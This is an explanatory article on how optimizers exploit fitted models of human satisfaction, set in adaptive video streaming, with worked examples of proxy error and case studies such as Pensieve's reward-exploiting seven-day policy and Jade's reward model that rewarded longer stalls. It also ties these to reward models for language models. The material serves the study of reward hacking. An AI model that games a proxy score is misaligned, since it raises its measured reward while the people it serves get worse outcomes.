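# Optimizing against fitted models of human satisfaction, and how optimizers exploit them

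## Ratings, fitted scores and why an optimizer finds their errors

Quality of experience (QoE) is the engineering term for how good a service seems to the person using it, as distinct from network measures such as bandwidth and packet loss. Koniuch (2025), in *Factors Influencing Quality of Experience by Users of Video Services*, traces the use of people's judgments back to early work on telegraph circuits and telephone transmission.

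The direct way to measure QoE is to ask people, but that is too slow for a streaming player, which has to choose every few seconds which version of a film to fetch next. Engineers instead collect ratings of some hundreds of clips, fit a model that predicts the ratings, and use its predictions in place of new ratings. A fitted satisfaction model is any model, from a short formula to a large neural network, whose parameters were chosen to match human ratings or choices. The number it gives is a proxy score. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for outputs with a high proxy score, such as trying out encoder settings, gradient descent (changing numbers step by step in the direction that raises the score), or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers of image generators and language models now work the same way, and they call the fitted model a reward model.

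No fitted model matches people's judgments on every output. When an engineer uses one to grade existing clips, its errors affect good and bad clips alike and mostly cancel out. But an optimizer searches for high scores, so it finds outputs that the model overrates as well as outputs that people would like. An exploit is an output that raises the proxy score without raising the satisfaction people would report. Over-optimization means pushing the proxy score so far that real satisfaction stops rising or starts to fall. How much of either to expect depends a good deal on what kinds of errors the model has, some of which originate in the rating test.

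### Running a rating test

*Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) sets out the standard procedure for rating television pictures. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has been revising the text since the 1970s. The experimenter recruits at least 15 observers, checks their eyesight and colour vision, and excludes anyone who helped to develop the system under test. Training clips show the observers the kinds of defect they will see. A session lasts half an hour at most and opens with about five dummy clips, whose scores don't count, so that the observers' opinions can settle. The remaining clips are shown in random order.

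In the most common design, absolute category rating, observers see one clip at a time and score it on a five-point scale from Excellent (5) to Bad (1), as they did in *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (2025). Other tests use a scale from 0 to 100. The average over the panel is the mean opinion score, or MOS. If observer i gives the clip a score uᵢ and there are N observers,

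MOS = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N.

The ITU asks experimenters to report a 95% confidence interval with every mean score. The interval extends 1.96 × S/√N on either side of the mean, where S is the standard deviation of the scores and N is the number of observers. If 15 observers give scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the interval extends about 0.4 points each way, and halving it takes 60 observers.

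In some tests, observers compare clips instead of rating each one. They may place the second of two clips on a seven-point scale from much worse to much better than the first, or just pick the better one. In *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment* (2026), participants recruited online installed an Android app that logged their screen's brightness and the light around them while they compared 12 pairs of videos. Two of the pairs had an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who missed it.

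The ITU warns against reading MOS values in absolute terms, because people's judgments shift with the range of quality in the session. A mediocre clip scores higher when the others are badly degraded. Scores also depend on a clip's content, and the usual correction for this is the difference MOS, which *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (2025) defines as the average gap between the scores of a pristine clip and its degraded version. This removes some of the effect of the scene, but the ends of the scale are still not fixed.

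### Fitting a model to the answers

Regression takes the MOS as its target. Let xⱼ stand for whatever the model receives about clip j (bitrate, seconds of frozen playback, the pixels themselves), yⱼ for the clip's MOS, and f for the model with parameters θ. The engineer picks the θ that minimizes the mean squared error over n clips:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ; θ))².

An error of one point adds four times as much to the loss as an error of half a point. If two clips have the same x, the model must give them the same score even if people rate them differently, and the score that minimizes the loss is their average rating. *Adaptive Streaming* (Duanmu, 2021) fits a QoE model for streaming with this loss, plus a penalty that keeps the function smooth where ratings are scarce.

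Pairwise answers need a different loss, since nobody has given a number to predict. The typical choice, according to Saupe (2025), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, is a probabilistic model based on Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. Each clip i has a hidden quality μᵢ, and the chance that a viewer prefers clip i to clip j is Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. With rᵢⱼ for the share of viewers who preferred i to j, the loss is

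L(μ) = − Σ rᵢⱼ log Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ).

Two clips of equal quality each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a quality gap of 1, the better clip's chance is 84%, so a viewer who prefers it adds about 0.17 to the loss and one who prefers the other clip adds about 1.84. To score clips that nobody has compared, the engineer replaces μᵢ with a model f(xᵢ; θ) and minimizes the loss over θ. Replacing Φ with a logistic curve gives the usual loss for reward models of language. The formula uses only differences in quality, so adding 10 to every clip's quality changes nothing. A pairwise model can therefore rank outputs without any information on whether people would find even the best one acceptable.

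### Why a good correlation is weak evidence

Developers usually validate a model by setting aside some rated clips and correlating its predictions with the clips' MOS. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's measure how well the model reproduces the clips' order. Agreement among the raters provides a rough benchmark. The survey *Video Quality Assessment* (2024) describes measuring it by repeatedly splitting the raters into two random halves and correlating the halves' scores.

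All of these tests use clips that somebody else chose. Held-out clips often come from the same laboratory as the training clips, with the same encoders and the same kinds of defects. Even a change of data set can make a model much less accurate. Duanmu tested eleven models on four sets of rated streams that he had not used to fit his own. VideoATLAS, a learned model, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.675 on one set and 0.100 on another. These were ordinary streams that no one had optimized to raise VideoATLAS's score.

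When a test set ranges from unwatchable to flawless, much of a model's measured accuracy comes from telling those extremes apart. An optimizer quickly discards the bad outputs and chooses among those that score near the top, where real differences in quality are small but the model's errors can be just as large.

Duanmu therefore added what he calls best-case validation, which means optimizing for each model and then asking people about the results. He took four QoE models, including his own, and computed the best possible sequence of choices for each over recorded network conditions. Future bandwidth was known in advance, so forecasting errors could not affect the comparison. Fifteen viewers compared the resulting 192 streams in pairs and preferred those optimized for his model. The margin was smaller on 4G recordings, where bandwidth was plentiful, as one would expect if the models differ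 mostly in which sacrifices they lead to. The test was small and Duanmu was evaluating his own model, but unlike a correlation table, it covers the outputs that optimization produces.

### Noise in the fit, and the best of 100 candidates

A model fitted to people's ratings can mispredict their satisfaction for four reasons: the fit is noisy, the inputs are unlike the ones people rated, the model doesn't measure some properties that people mind, or answers to the test question don't match satisfaction in use.

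Noise is the mildest of these. Panels are small, and raters read the scale differently, get tired or click at random. Screening helps, though it's hard to know how much. Saupe tested standard screening methods against deliberately awkward raters and found that one ITU method looked best by a common criterion, even though its error against the true quality was about twice that of the other methods. Rating noise also affects decisions based on the ratings. *Video Quality Assessment for Resolution Cross-Over in Live Sports* (2025) simulated panels of 33 people to find the crossover at which an encoder should switch from one resolution to another. With the true quality values fixed in advance, noise alone could move the crossover a long way.

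To see what an optimizer does with errors of this sort, suppose true satisfaction T and the model's error E are independent and normal with mean 0 across possible outputs. T has variance 1, E has variance 0.5, and the proxy score is P = T + E.

The variances of independent quantities add, so P has variance 1.5 and standard deviation √1.5 ≈ 1.225. The covariance of P and T is the variance of T, which is 1. Their correlation is therefore 1/(1 × 1.225) ≈ 0.82, which most developers would consider good enough to publish.

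Suppose an optimizer now draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, P. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.508. Since P has a standard deviation of 1.225, the winner's expected proxy score is 2.508 × 1.225 ≈ 3.07.

For normal variables the expected truth at a given proxy score is a fixed fraction of the score, namely the covariance divided by the variance of P:

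E[T | P] = (1/1.5) × P = ⅔P.

So the winner's expected true value is ⅔ × 3.07 ≈ 2.05. The other 1.02 points are error, because the search selected for error as well as quality.

The winner's score of 3.07 is well above its expected true value, but choosing it was still right. A candidate picked at random has an expected true value of 0, and a perfect judge would have got 2.51 from the same hundred. Selecting on the flawed score captured about 82% of that gain. More search still helps, so error alone does not make optimization harmful. With 10,000 candidates, the expected proxy score rises to about 4.72 and the expected true value to about 3.14, although the gap between them widens.

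Selecting on the proxy does make it a less accurate measure. In the top 1% of a large pool of such outputs, ranked by proxy score, the correlation between proxy and truth is only about 0.40, because the scores now lie close together while the part of the truth they can't predict (a variance of one third) is as large as before. Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Taken literally, that is too strong for this example, where the measure gets worse but is still worth using.

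This analysis assumes that the error is normally distributed and independent of T. If rare errors are enormous (a heavy-tailed distribution), the winner's high score may come almost entirely from error. If errors grow in the direction the optimizer pushes, true satisfaction can fall while the score rises. The remaining kinds of disagreement matter because they can produce errors that grow in this way.

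### Extrapolation and missing properties

A fitted model returns a number for any input, including inputs far from anything people rated. The ITU advises including difficult material when choosing test clips, because one cannot extrapolate from easy material to hard.

Even a careful model like Duanmu's has gaps. It scores each chunk of video from its picture quality, the length of any freeze, and the change in quality since the previous chunk. Some combinations of the three never occur in the training data, so their values come from the smoothness penalty and from rules he took from earlier experiments, such as that a longer freeze never improves the viewer's experience. His table of values stops at freezes of 10 seconds, and he extrapolates beyond that. These guesses are sensible, and the rules prevent the most absurd exploits. But nothing keeps an optimizer where the ratings are dense.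 If the model scores some combination outside that region too generously, the search will tend to end up there, and testing on held-out clips from the dense region won't reveal the error.

More ratings of the same kind would reduce noise, and ratings in the right places would fix extrapolation errors, but neither helps when the model lacks the relevant input. Many streaming formulas use bitrate, the amount of data per second, as a proxy for picture quality. The bitrate needed for a given quality varies a great deal with the scene, because strong motion is harder to compress than a still face. In Duanmu's comparison, a formula based on bitrate had a weighted average correlation of 0.466 with people's ratings, while one he describes as identical except that it uses a perceptual quality score had 0.713.

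An optimizer working on the bitrate formula will send more data for a scene that already looks perfect, because each extra bit raises the score. The viewer sees no difference. Everyone else on the connection gets less data, which is Duanmu's main complaint about the practice. The result is worse when the optimizer can raise the score by sacrificing a property the model doesn't measure. If a model measured sharpness but ignored ugly halos around edges, its score would keep rising with more sharpening long after people began to object.

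### The question raters answer

Even a model that predicted ratings perfectly would only predict answers to a particular question, which experimenters work hard to keep narrow. In *Satellite Streaming Video QoE Prediction* (2024), experimenters advised participants not to let a video's entertainment value affect their scores. That is good practice for studying a satellite link, but it means the scores leave out much of the reason people watch videos.

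When Koniuch asked people to recall real occasions of watching, they gave most weight to the content and the company, and less to the device or the network. Koniuch then varied emotional content and company in two rating experiments. Neither factor changed the category ratings, which followed picture quality almost entirely. The test arguably succeeds, since it isolates what it is meant to isolate, but the result is less reassuring for anyone who plans to maximize the ratings, because they barely reflect what people say they care about most.

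*Fix Your Netflix Experiment* (Janowski, Pinson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of ratings with behaviour. Forty people each watched a film on Netflix, usually one they had chosen, on a sofa in front of a 55-inch television. About every 90 seconds the system dropped the stream to the next lower bitrate. Viewers were told to get up and press a button beside the television as soon as the quality disturbed their viewing. Pressing it restored the best available picture. Some months later, 35 of them came back for an ordinary rating test, in which they scored 171 five-second clips on the five-point scale. Janowski and colleagues related the button presses to the ratings using VMAF, Netflix's fitted quality score, which runs from 0 to 100.

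By the usual standard VMAF did very well. Its correlation with the MOS of the clips was 0.92. The button told them something else about the same people. For each of the 31 viewers left after data cleaning, they fitted a curve for the probability of a press at VMAF level v:

p(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − v))).

Here α is the level at which the viewer has an even chance of getting up, and β describes how consistent the viewer is. The thresholds α were spread almost evenly over a wide range. One viewer tolerated nothing below 91, while another watched an entire film at 34. Even so, the two did not rate clips very differently. Across the panel, viewers' general generosity as raters correlated with their thresholds at −0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variance. Four viewers never let the film fall below 80, yet 14 to 24% of their ratings of clips below 80 were "good" or "excellent".

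To find a better link, Janowski and colleagues assumed that a viewer's threshold for action sits at the border between "fair" and "good" on that viewer's own scale. They estimated this threshold from the ratings, and it had a correlation of 0.38 with the threshold from the button. The plot seemed to show two groups of viewers. When they separated the groups by hand and moved the border for the more demanding group up to between "good" and "excellent", the correlation rose to 0.89. If that holds up, ratings carry far more information about behaviour than the weak figures suggest. But they chose the groups by looking at the same data the split was supposed to explain, and they say they have no other way yet to tell which group a viewer belongs to. Until someone repeats the split on new viewers, the 0.89 is mostly a hypothesis to test.

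According to the same paper, companies often treat "good or better" as a fixed target, though a MOS is only relative. If the two groups are real, a stream that just reaches "good" on average would satisfy the relaxed viewers but not the demanding ones, and an optimizer that receives only the average can't tell the two groups apart.

Button presses aren't the same as satisfaction either. The instructions warned viewers that the quality could drop, which few people hear before watching a film at home, and getting off a sofa in a laboratory is very different from cancelling a subscription. The analysis also left out three people who never pressed the button. One had not understood the task, but another reported that the quality never fell low enough to make them press, and may have been the most tolerant viewer in the study. Janowski and colleagues are unsure whether the demanding group needed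 a better picture or pressed whenever they noticed a flaw. They suggest adding a second button, within reach of the sofa, for flaws that viewers notice but don't mind.

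## Video streaming with a hand-weighted satisfaction formula

A streaming service can't tell in advance how fast a viewer's connection will be, and the speed changes during the film. So the service cuts each film into chunks of a few seconds and encodes every chunk at several bitrates, a set called the bitrate ladder. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017), the main test video has 48 chunks of about four seconds each and a ladder of six rungs: 0.3, 0.75, 1.2, 1.85, 2.85 and 4.3 megabits per second (Mbps). An adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm chooses the rung before each download.

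The player stores downloaded chunks in a buffer and plays from it. While a chunk downloads, the buffer drains by one second every second, and when the chunk arrives, the buffer grows by the chunk's length. On a 2.3 Mbps connection, a four-second chunk at 1.85 Mbps holds 7.4 megabits and takes 3.2 seconds to arrive, so the buffer gains 0.8 seconds. The same chunk at 4.3 Mbps takes 7.5 seconds, so the buffer loses 3.5 seconds. If the buffer empties, playback stalls until the next chunk arrives. The stall may come several chunks after the choice that caused it, so a good ABR algorithm has to plan ahead.

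### The formula and where its weights came from

Viewers want a sharp picture, no stalls and few visible jumps in quality, and on a slow connection they can't have all of these. To let an algorithm trade one against another, engineers combine them in a single score. The usual formula is one that Yin and others used in 2015 for MPC (model predictive control), an algorithm that plans a few chunks ahead. For a video of N chunks,

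QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|.

Here Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q converts bitrate into quality, Tₙ is the number of seconds the video stalls while chunk n loads, and μ is the penalty per second of stalling. The last sum penalizes every change in quality, up or down.

In the linear version, q(R) is the bitrate in Mbps and μ is 4.3. The logarithmic version sets μ to 2.66 and uses q(R) = ln(R/R_min), where R_min is the lowest available bitrate, so each doubling of the bitrate adds the same amount of quality.

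Mao and colleagues list these weights without explaining them. Each happens to equal the quality of the top rung, since the highest bitrate is 4.3 Mbps and ln(4.3/0.3) is 2.66. One stalled second therefore cancels one chunk at the best quality. If that is the reason for the numbers, they are based on the bitrate ladder and are little evidence of how much viewers mind stalls. Adding an 8 Mbps rung would raise the 4.3 penalty to 8, although viewers would mind a stall as much as before. A third version, meant for viewers who strongly prefer high definition, doesn't follow this convention. Its top rung is worth 20, and its penalty for a stalled second is 8.

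This is not strictly a fitted satisfaction model, because nobody chose its parameters to match people's answers. Its general shape is reasonable, and researchers have calibrated other streaming formulas against opinion or behaviour, but its particular numbers have no such support. Duanmu's comparison also showed that bitrate is a poor stand-in for picture quality. Engineers can replace bitrate in the formula with a score such as VMAF, or replace the hand-set weights with a network fitted to ratings, as in the later system Jade.

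Mao and colleagues knew that viewers' preferences differ a great deal, so they tested all three versions of the formula. But Naresh, Saxena and Gupta (2023) still used the weights 4.3 and 2.66 in *PPO-ABR*, and justified the formula by its wide use in earlier work.

### How Pensieve learns from the score

MPC forecasts the connection's speed from the last five downloads, scores every possible sequence for the next five chunks, and fetches the first chunk of the best sequence. It depends on the forecast being right. Mao and colleagues' Pensieve makes no explicit forecast. It trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, by having it stream video many times and rewarding it according to the formula.

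The policy is a neural network that receives the download speeds and times of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the current buffer level, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate chosen. It returns a probability for each bitrate. It trains in a simulator that replays recorded network speeds, mostly from American broadband lines and Norwegian 3G phones, and tracks the buffer. After each simulated download, the policy receives that chunk's share of the formula: its quality, minus 4.3 times any stall time in the linear version, minus the change in quality from the previous chunk.

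The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α Σₜ ∇ log π(sₜ, aₜ) A(sₜ, aₜ).

In this rule, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses rung a in situation s, and α sets the size of the step. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much more total reward follows from that choice than from the policy's average choice in the same situation. A second network estimates that average. The update makes a choice more likely if it turns out better than average and less likely if it turns out worse. Another term keeps the choices fairly random at the beginning, so that the policy doesn't settle on the first acceptable strategy it finds. Rewards count for 1% less with each chunk further into the future.

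The simulator processes 100 hours of video in ten minutes, and a full training run took about four hours. Across the three versions of the formula, Pensieve's average score was 12 to 25% higher than that of the best existing algorithm. Mao and colleagues also tested it on a cellular network, a coffee shop's Wi-Fi and a link between Shanghai and Boston, and it again scored highest. But in all of these tests, they graded the policy with the formula they had trained it on. The results are therefore good evidence that Pensieve optimizes the score well, but they provide no evidence about whether viewers were more satisfied.

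### The seven-day policy

In *Tiyuntsong*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2018) trained Pensieve with its default settings for about seven days, some forty times as long as the original run. The resulting policy was very simple: it fetched the lowest bitrate until the buffer was full enough to allow the highest, then switched. Its score stayed high. They called this a trap because a weighted sum guides the optimizer poorly, so the policy can score well while breaking the basic rules of good streaming.

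Their evidence is a description and a plot of one trained policy. They didn't ask viewers or report what a more sensible policy would have scored on the same network. A small example can supply part of that comparison. Suppose the connection runs at a constant 2.3 Mbps, the player has 8 seconds of video buffered, and ten four-second chunks remain. None of the following patterns causes a stall.

| Pattern | Summed quality (linear) | Charge for changes | Linear score | Logarithmic score | Buffer at the end |
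|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chunks at 1.85 Mbps | 18.5 | 0 | 18.5 | 18.2 | 15.8 s |
| Five at 0.3, then five at 4.3 | 23.0 | 4.0 | 19.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 s |
| Six at 1.85, then four at 2.85 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 21.5 | 19.5 | 8.9 s |

In the second row, the buffer climbs to about 25 seconds during the low-bitrate chunks and drains during the high-bitrate ones. The viewer gets twenty seconds of the worst available picture followed by twenty seconds of the best, and the linear formula scores this higher than forty steady seconds at 1.85 Mbps. This happens because linear quality only adds up megabits, so the sum is the same whether they arrive evenly or all at the end. The formula also penalizes the jump only once, however long the viewer has spent at the lowest quality.

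The gap in the bitrate ladder also hurts the steady pattern. The connection could carry more than 1.85 Mbps but not a steady 2.85, so the player leaves capacity unused and finishes with almost eight extra seconds in the buffer. The third pattern uses most of that unused capacity and beats the crude pattern by 2.5 points. No stall-free sequence that ends with at least 8 seconds buffered can score higher than 21.5.

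So the formula can't be the whole explanation. It wrongly ranks a pattern that many people would find annoying above a steady one, but an optimizer that had found the maximum would not have chosen that pattern here. Huang and colleagues' policy probably reflects poor training as well. Naresh and colleagues provide some support for this, using a different reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their policies scored 45.48 on the linear formula, compared with 37.45 for Pensieve on the same broadband and 3G recordings. But Mao and colleagues found Pensieve within 0.2% of the best achievable score in a simplified network where they could compute the optimum, so its training evidently works well in some settings and falls short of the optimum in others.

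In the logarithmic column, where only one function has changed, the crude pattern drops from second place to a distant third because the lowest rung now earns nothing and the highest earns little more than the middle ones. This example further complicates Huang and colleagues' argument that no amount of tuning can make a weighted score deliver what users want. The logarithm is still a guess about viewers, though arguably a better one than the function it replaces.

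The pattern may not always be an exploit. Mao and colleagues present a similar one as a success for their high-definition formula, which gives 3 points for quality at 1.2 Mbps and 12 at 1.85 Mbps. Their policy filled the buffer with 0.3 Mbps chunks, then switched straight to 1.85 Mbps and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds, while a cautious form of MPC stayed around the bitrates in between. If some viewers care that much about high definition, this is what they should get. Determining whether the policy had exploited the formula or served viewers well would have required showing people the streams.

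### Replacing the score, or retuning it

Huang and colleagues' remedy replaces the numerical score with a comparison between two policies. Both stream the same video over the same recorded network, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. A policy wins if it does better on either total stall time or total bitrate and no worse on the other. If one policy has the higher bitrate but also stalls more, the one with less stalling per unit of bitrate wins. Changes in bitrate are used only to break ties.

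In simulation, the resulting policy won 62 to 100% of its matches against existing algorithms, but the matches were decided by the same rule it had trained on, so the separate measurements are more informative. Compared with DynamicDASH, an established hand-designed algorithm, it had a 3.19% higher bitrate and 4.92% less stalling, and its bitrate changes at the 95th percentile were 16.47% smaller. Pensieve was far ahead on the formula's score in the same tests but had a poor average bitrate.

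The rule, however, is just as much a hand-made guess as the formula, and it does worse on the ten-chunk example. No pattern in the table stalls, so the one with the highest total bitrate wins. That is the crude pattern, with 23.0, which came second under the linear formula. Huang and colleagues' measurements suggest that their training didn't lead to this pattern, but the rule wouldn't have prevented it.

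In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) brought Pensieve's method to Facebook's web player. They kept a numerical reward but tuned its weights instead of treating them as facts about viewers. The reward has five adjustable numbers, covering the value of bitrate, the penalty for stall time and a separate amount for each stall. For each setting of the five, they trained a policy from scratch and measured its average video quality and stall rate in simulated sessions, using network recordings kept out of training. An automatic search used these results to choose the next settings, with the aim of finding the highest quality with a stall rate at most 5% above that of Facebook's existing algorithm.

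This protects against policies that earn a high reward under a badly chosen setting but have poor picture quality or stall too often, because the search then moves on to another setting. But the engineers didn't include changes in quality in either the reward or the search, so the crude pattern, with its high average bitrate and no stalls, could have passed. The outcomes also came from a simulator, and no one rated the streams before deployment.

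A second precaution may have mattered more: the engineers replaced the neural network with a simple formula before deployment. The network's choices were roughly linear, so they fitted a formula with three coefficients that sets a target bitrate from the predicted speed and the buffer level. The player then picks the highest available bitrate below the target. In simulation, this raised the average stall rate by 0.8% and the 95th percentile by 8.9%, but it let engineers read and check the whole policy. Because the target rises in proportion to the buffer, it also tends to pass through the middle bitrates on its way up, which makes a jump from the lowest bitrate to the highest less likely.

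In a week-long trial with more than 30 million sessions, the linear policy delivered 1.6% more bitrate than the existing algorithm and 0.4% less stalling. Watch time, the only one of these measures that records what viewers did, rose the least, by 0.2%. On slow connections, bitrate was 5.9% higher and there were 2.4% fewer stalls. These gains are smaller than those academic papers had reported for Pensieve and other algorithms. Mao and colleagues at Facebook point out that most web viewers have good connections, where there is little to gain.

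### Separating a bad reward from a bad network model

When a trained policy performs poorly in use, the reward may be wrong, or the simulated network may have been too unlike the real one. The best evidence on this comes from Puffer, a free website run by Stanford researchers that streams live American television. Puffer randomly assigns each session to one of several ABR algorithms, and viewers don't know which one they have. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) compared five algorithms over about seven months and 458,801 streams. By the

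 paper's final version (2020), Puffer had streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users.

They measured picture quality with SSIM, a full-reference metric, which means that it compares each encoded chunk with the original. The stall ratio is the share of viewing time during which playback is frozen. The 2019 results were:

| Algorithm | Stall ratio | Mean SSIM | Mean time on site |
|---|---|---|---|
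| Fugu | 0.12% | 16.9 dB | 32.6 min |
| MPC | 0.25% | 16.8 dB | 27.9 min |
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.8 dB | 29.6 min |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.5 dB | 28.5 min |
| Cautious MPC | 0.10% | 16.2 dB | 27.4 min |

Buffer-based control is an old, simple method that chooses video quality mainly by how full the buffer is. It delivered better picture quality than Pensieve, and the difference in stalls was within the margin of error. Pensieve's paper had reported the opposite ranking.

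Part of Pensieve's deficit comes from its reward. Yan and colleagues couldn't modify the released code to optimize SSIM, so Pensieve still maximized bitrate and delivered less picture quality per byte than the algorithms that maximized average SSIM. But Pensieve was also the only one of the five algorithms trained in a simulator, so we can't tell from its result alone how much of the deficit each cause accounts for.

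Fugu, the researchers' own algorithm, allows a cleaner comparison because it differs from MPC only in how it predicts download times. Both use the same planning method and the same objective, which is SSIM, minus the change in SSIM, minus 100 for every stalled second. MPC predicts from an average of the last five speeds, while Fugu uses a neural network, trained on data from Puffer's viewers, that gives a probability for each range of download times. With the reward held fixed, better prediction cut the stall ratio from 0.25% to 0.12%. In a separate trial, Yan and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a single best guess, and stalling rose to between three and nine times the normal level.

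Yan and colleagues then trained another copy of Fugu, with the same planner and objective, on an imitation network that replayed recorded American broadband speeds, much as Pensieve's evaluation had done. On real connections this copy did far worse than every other algorithm, and they call its performance "horrible". A fault in the objective can't explain the difference, because the version trained on real data had the same objective and did best overall.

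This shows that errors in the network model alone can ruin a policy, but it doesn't show that the reward was right. No two algorithms in the trial differed only in what they maximized, and Yan and colleagues chose the weight of 100 by hand, like the earlier 4.3. A mismatch between simulated and real networks also can't have produced the pattern that Huang and colleagues saw in the seven-day Pensieve policy, because they trained and tested it in simulation. Such a mismatch could still have made the policy even worse for real viewers.

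The mismatch appears to come more from conditions missing from the recordings than from networks changing over time. Puffer's researchers retrained Fugu every day and, to their surprise, couldn't distinguish it from a copy trained six months earlier. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) covers almost three years and reports that daily retraining improved SSIM by only 0.17% and reduced stalling by 4.17% compared with a version frozen in February 2019.

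Small differences in stalling are very hard to measure. Only 3% of the streams in the main experiment had a stall, and a few very bad connections accounted for much of the total stalling. Even with 1.75 years of video per algorithm, the 95% confidence interval on a stall ratio extended 10 to 17% on either side. Many of the gains reported in the ABR literature are about that size and are based on only hours or days of data. Yan and colleagues also note that the Facebook trial didn't detect a change in stalling beyond statistical noise.

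Puffer recorded no ratings, so its closest evidence of what viewers thought is how long they stayed. People whose sessions ran on Fugu stayed 10 to 20% longer on average than the others. The difference came entirely from the longest 5% of sessions, those over two and a half hours. Below that, the distributions were nearly identical. Yan and colleagues say they don't fully understand the effect. If better streaming kept people watching, one would expect some difference in the shorter sessions too.

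## Video streaming with a satisfaction model learned from ratings

Hand-set weights carry little information about viewers, so the natural next step is to learn the score from viewers' ratings and train the bitrate controller on that score. *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called Jade, using a method from language model training. Huang also led the seven-day Pensieve experiment.

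### How much viewers disagree

Jade's ratings come from SQoE-IV, a public data set described in *Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* (Duanmu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). It contains 1,350 streaming sessions of about half a minute each, one for each combination of five short clips, two encoders, nine recorded networks, five ABR algorithms and three screens (a phone, a computer monitor and a 4K television). Ninety-seven people took part, but each used only one screen, so each session has about 32 raters and the whole set has about 43,200 scores. Each viewer spent about five and a half hours over three days scoring sessions on a 100-point scale, and pressed a key at every stall to show that they were paying attention.

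The scores have a standard deviation of 17.35 points. With 32 raters, the 95% confidence interval on a session's mean score extends about 6 points each way, which is tolerable, but individual raters disagreed widely. Huang and colleagues show that some sessions received scores from 0 to 100, and that the highest and lowest scores were at least 50 points apart on nearly every session. When the picture scored 70 on VMAF and playback stalled for more than a second, ratings ran from 10 to 80.

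Some of this only reflects how people use the scale. One viewer never gave a score below 60, while others' scores started from 0. But viewers also want different things. About 90% of Duanmu and colleagues' viewers preferred a stream that moved between quality levels to one that stayed low, and the rest preferred the steady one. Some viewers minded stalls much more than a poor picture, some the reverse, and some minded both.

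### Learning the order of the sessions

Averaging raw scores gives more influence to people who use more of the scale. Suppose three viewers score session A at 70, 80 and 10, and session B at 65, 76 and 60. Two of the three prefer A, but B has the higher mean, 67 against 53.

Huang and colleagues therefore ignored the size of the scores and kept only each viewer's own ordering. For two sessions i and j that the same person rated, let a be 1 if the person scored i higher, −1 if they scored j higher, and 0 for a tie. The loss on the pair is

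L = −log σ(a(rᵢ − rⱼ)) if a ≠ 0, and (rᵢ − rⱼ)² if a = 0,

where r is the model's score for a session and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The first case is the usual pairwise loss for language reward models, and the second pulls tied sessions together.

They fitted two models this way, a linear model and a small neural network. The linear model has four weights, for picture quality (measured by VMAF), stall time, rises in quality and falls in quality. The neural network receives the VMAF, bitrate and stall time of each of the seven chunks in a session, so it can respond to the order of events as well as to totals.

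The linear model's formula subtracts the stall term, but the paper gives the stall weight as −0.215, so as printed, each second of stalling raises the score. The paper's plot shows the linear model's score falling as stalls lengthen, so the minus sign on the weight is almost certainly a mistake and the intended penalty is 0.215 per second.

The share of rating pairs that each model orders as the viewer did is as follows. Guessing would get about half.

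| Score | Measure of picture quality | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve's formula | Bitrate | 61.25% |
| Puffer's formula | SSIM | 62.59% |
| Jade's linear model | VMAF | 67.26% |
| Mean opinion score itself | None | 72.15% |
| Jade's neural network | VMAF | 75.47% |

The network even beats the mean opinion score, which Huang and colleagues take as proof that fitting to averages is a mistake. That may be right, but the test favored the network. They held out one fifth of the pairs rather than one fifth of the sessions, so nearly every session in the test pairs must also have appeared in training, in other pairs or with other viewers. A network can partly memorize 1,350 sessions, unlike a model with four weights. The network's eight-point lead is probably smaller on new streams.

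### The accurate model's mistake about stalls

Huang and colleagues then plotted what each model predicts as stalls get longer. The linear model's score falls steadily, while the network's sometimes rises. With VMAF fixed at 10, which indicates very poor picture quality, the network may predict higher satisfaction for a longer stall. With VMAF at 80, its score shows a similar rise at around 0.8 seconds.

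This doesn't reflect how viewers respond. In the same data, Duanmu and colleagues found that ratings of sessions near VMAF 80 fell at every step as stalls grew, more slowly from about 2 seconds and more steeply from about 6. The more likely cause is a shortage of ratings. With 13 bitrates and seven chunks, there are 13⁷, or about 63 million, possible sequences even without stalls, but SQoE-IV covers 1,350 sessions, so the network has to estimate satisfaction for the rest.

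An earlier model, KSQI, ruled out such answers. Duanmu, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe it in *A Knowledge-Driven Quality-of-Experience Model for Adaptive Streaming Videos*. They allowed only functions that agree with a list of findings from viewing experiments. The function must never reward a longer stall, must penalize a stall more when it follows a good picture, and must penalize two short stalls at least as much as one stall of the same total length. KSQI ordered 66.70% of Jade's test pairs correctly. The neural network does almost nine percentage points better, so an engineer choosing by accuracy alone would pick it.

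Huang and colleagues tested the consequences in simulation, using recorded American broadband speeds. They first used the neural network as the objective for the cautious version of MPC. Its stall ratio was 11.47%, nearly double that of the same planner with the linear model. Unlike the Puffer trial, this comparison kept the planner and its forecasts the same and changed only the objective.

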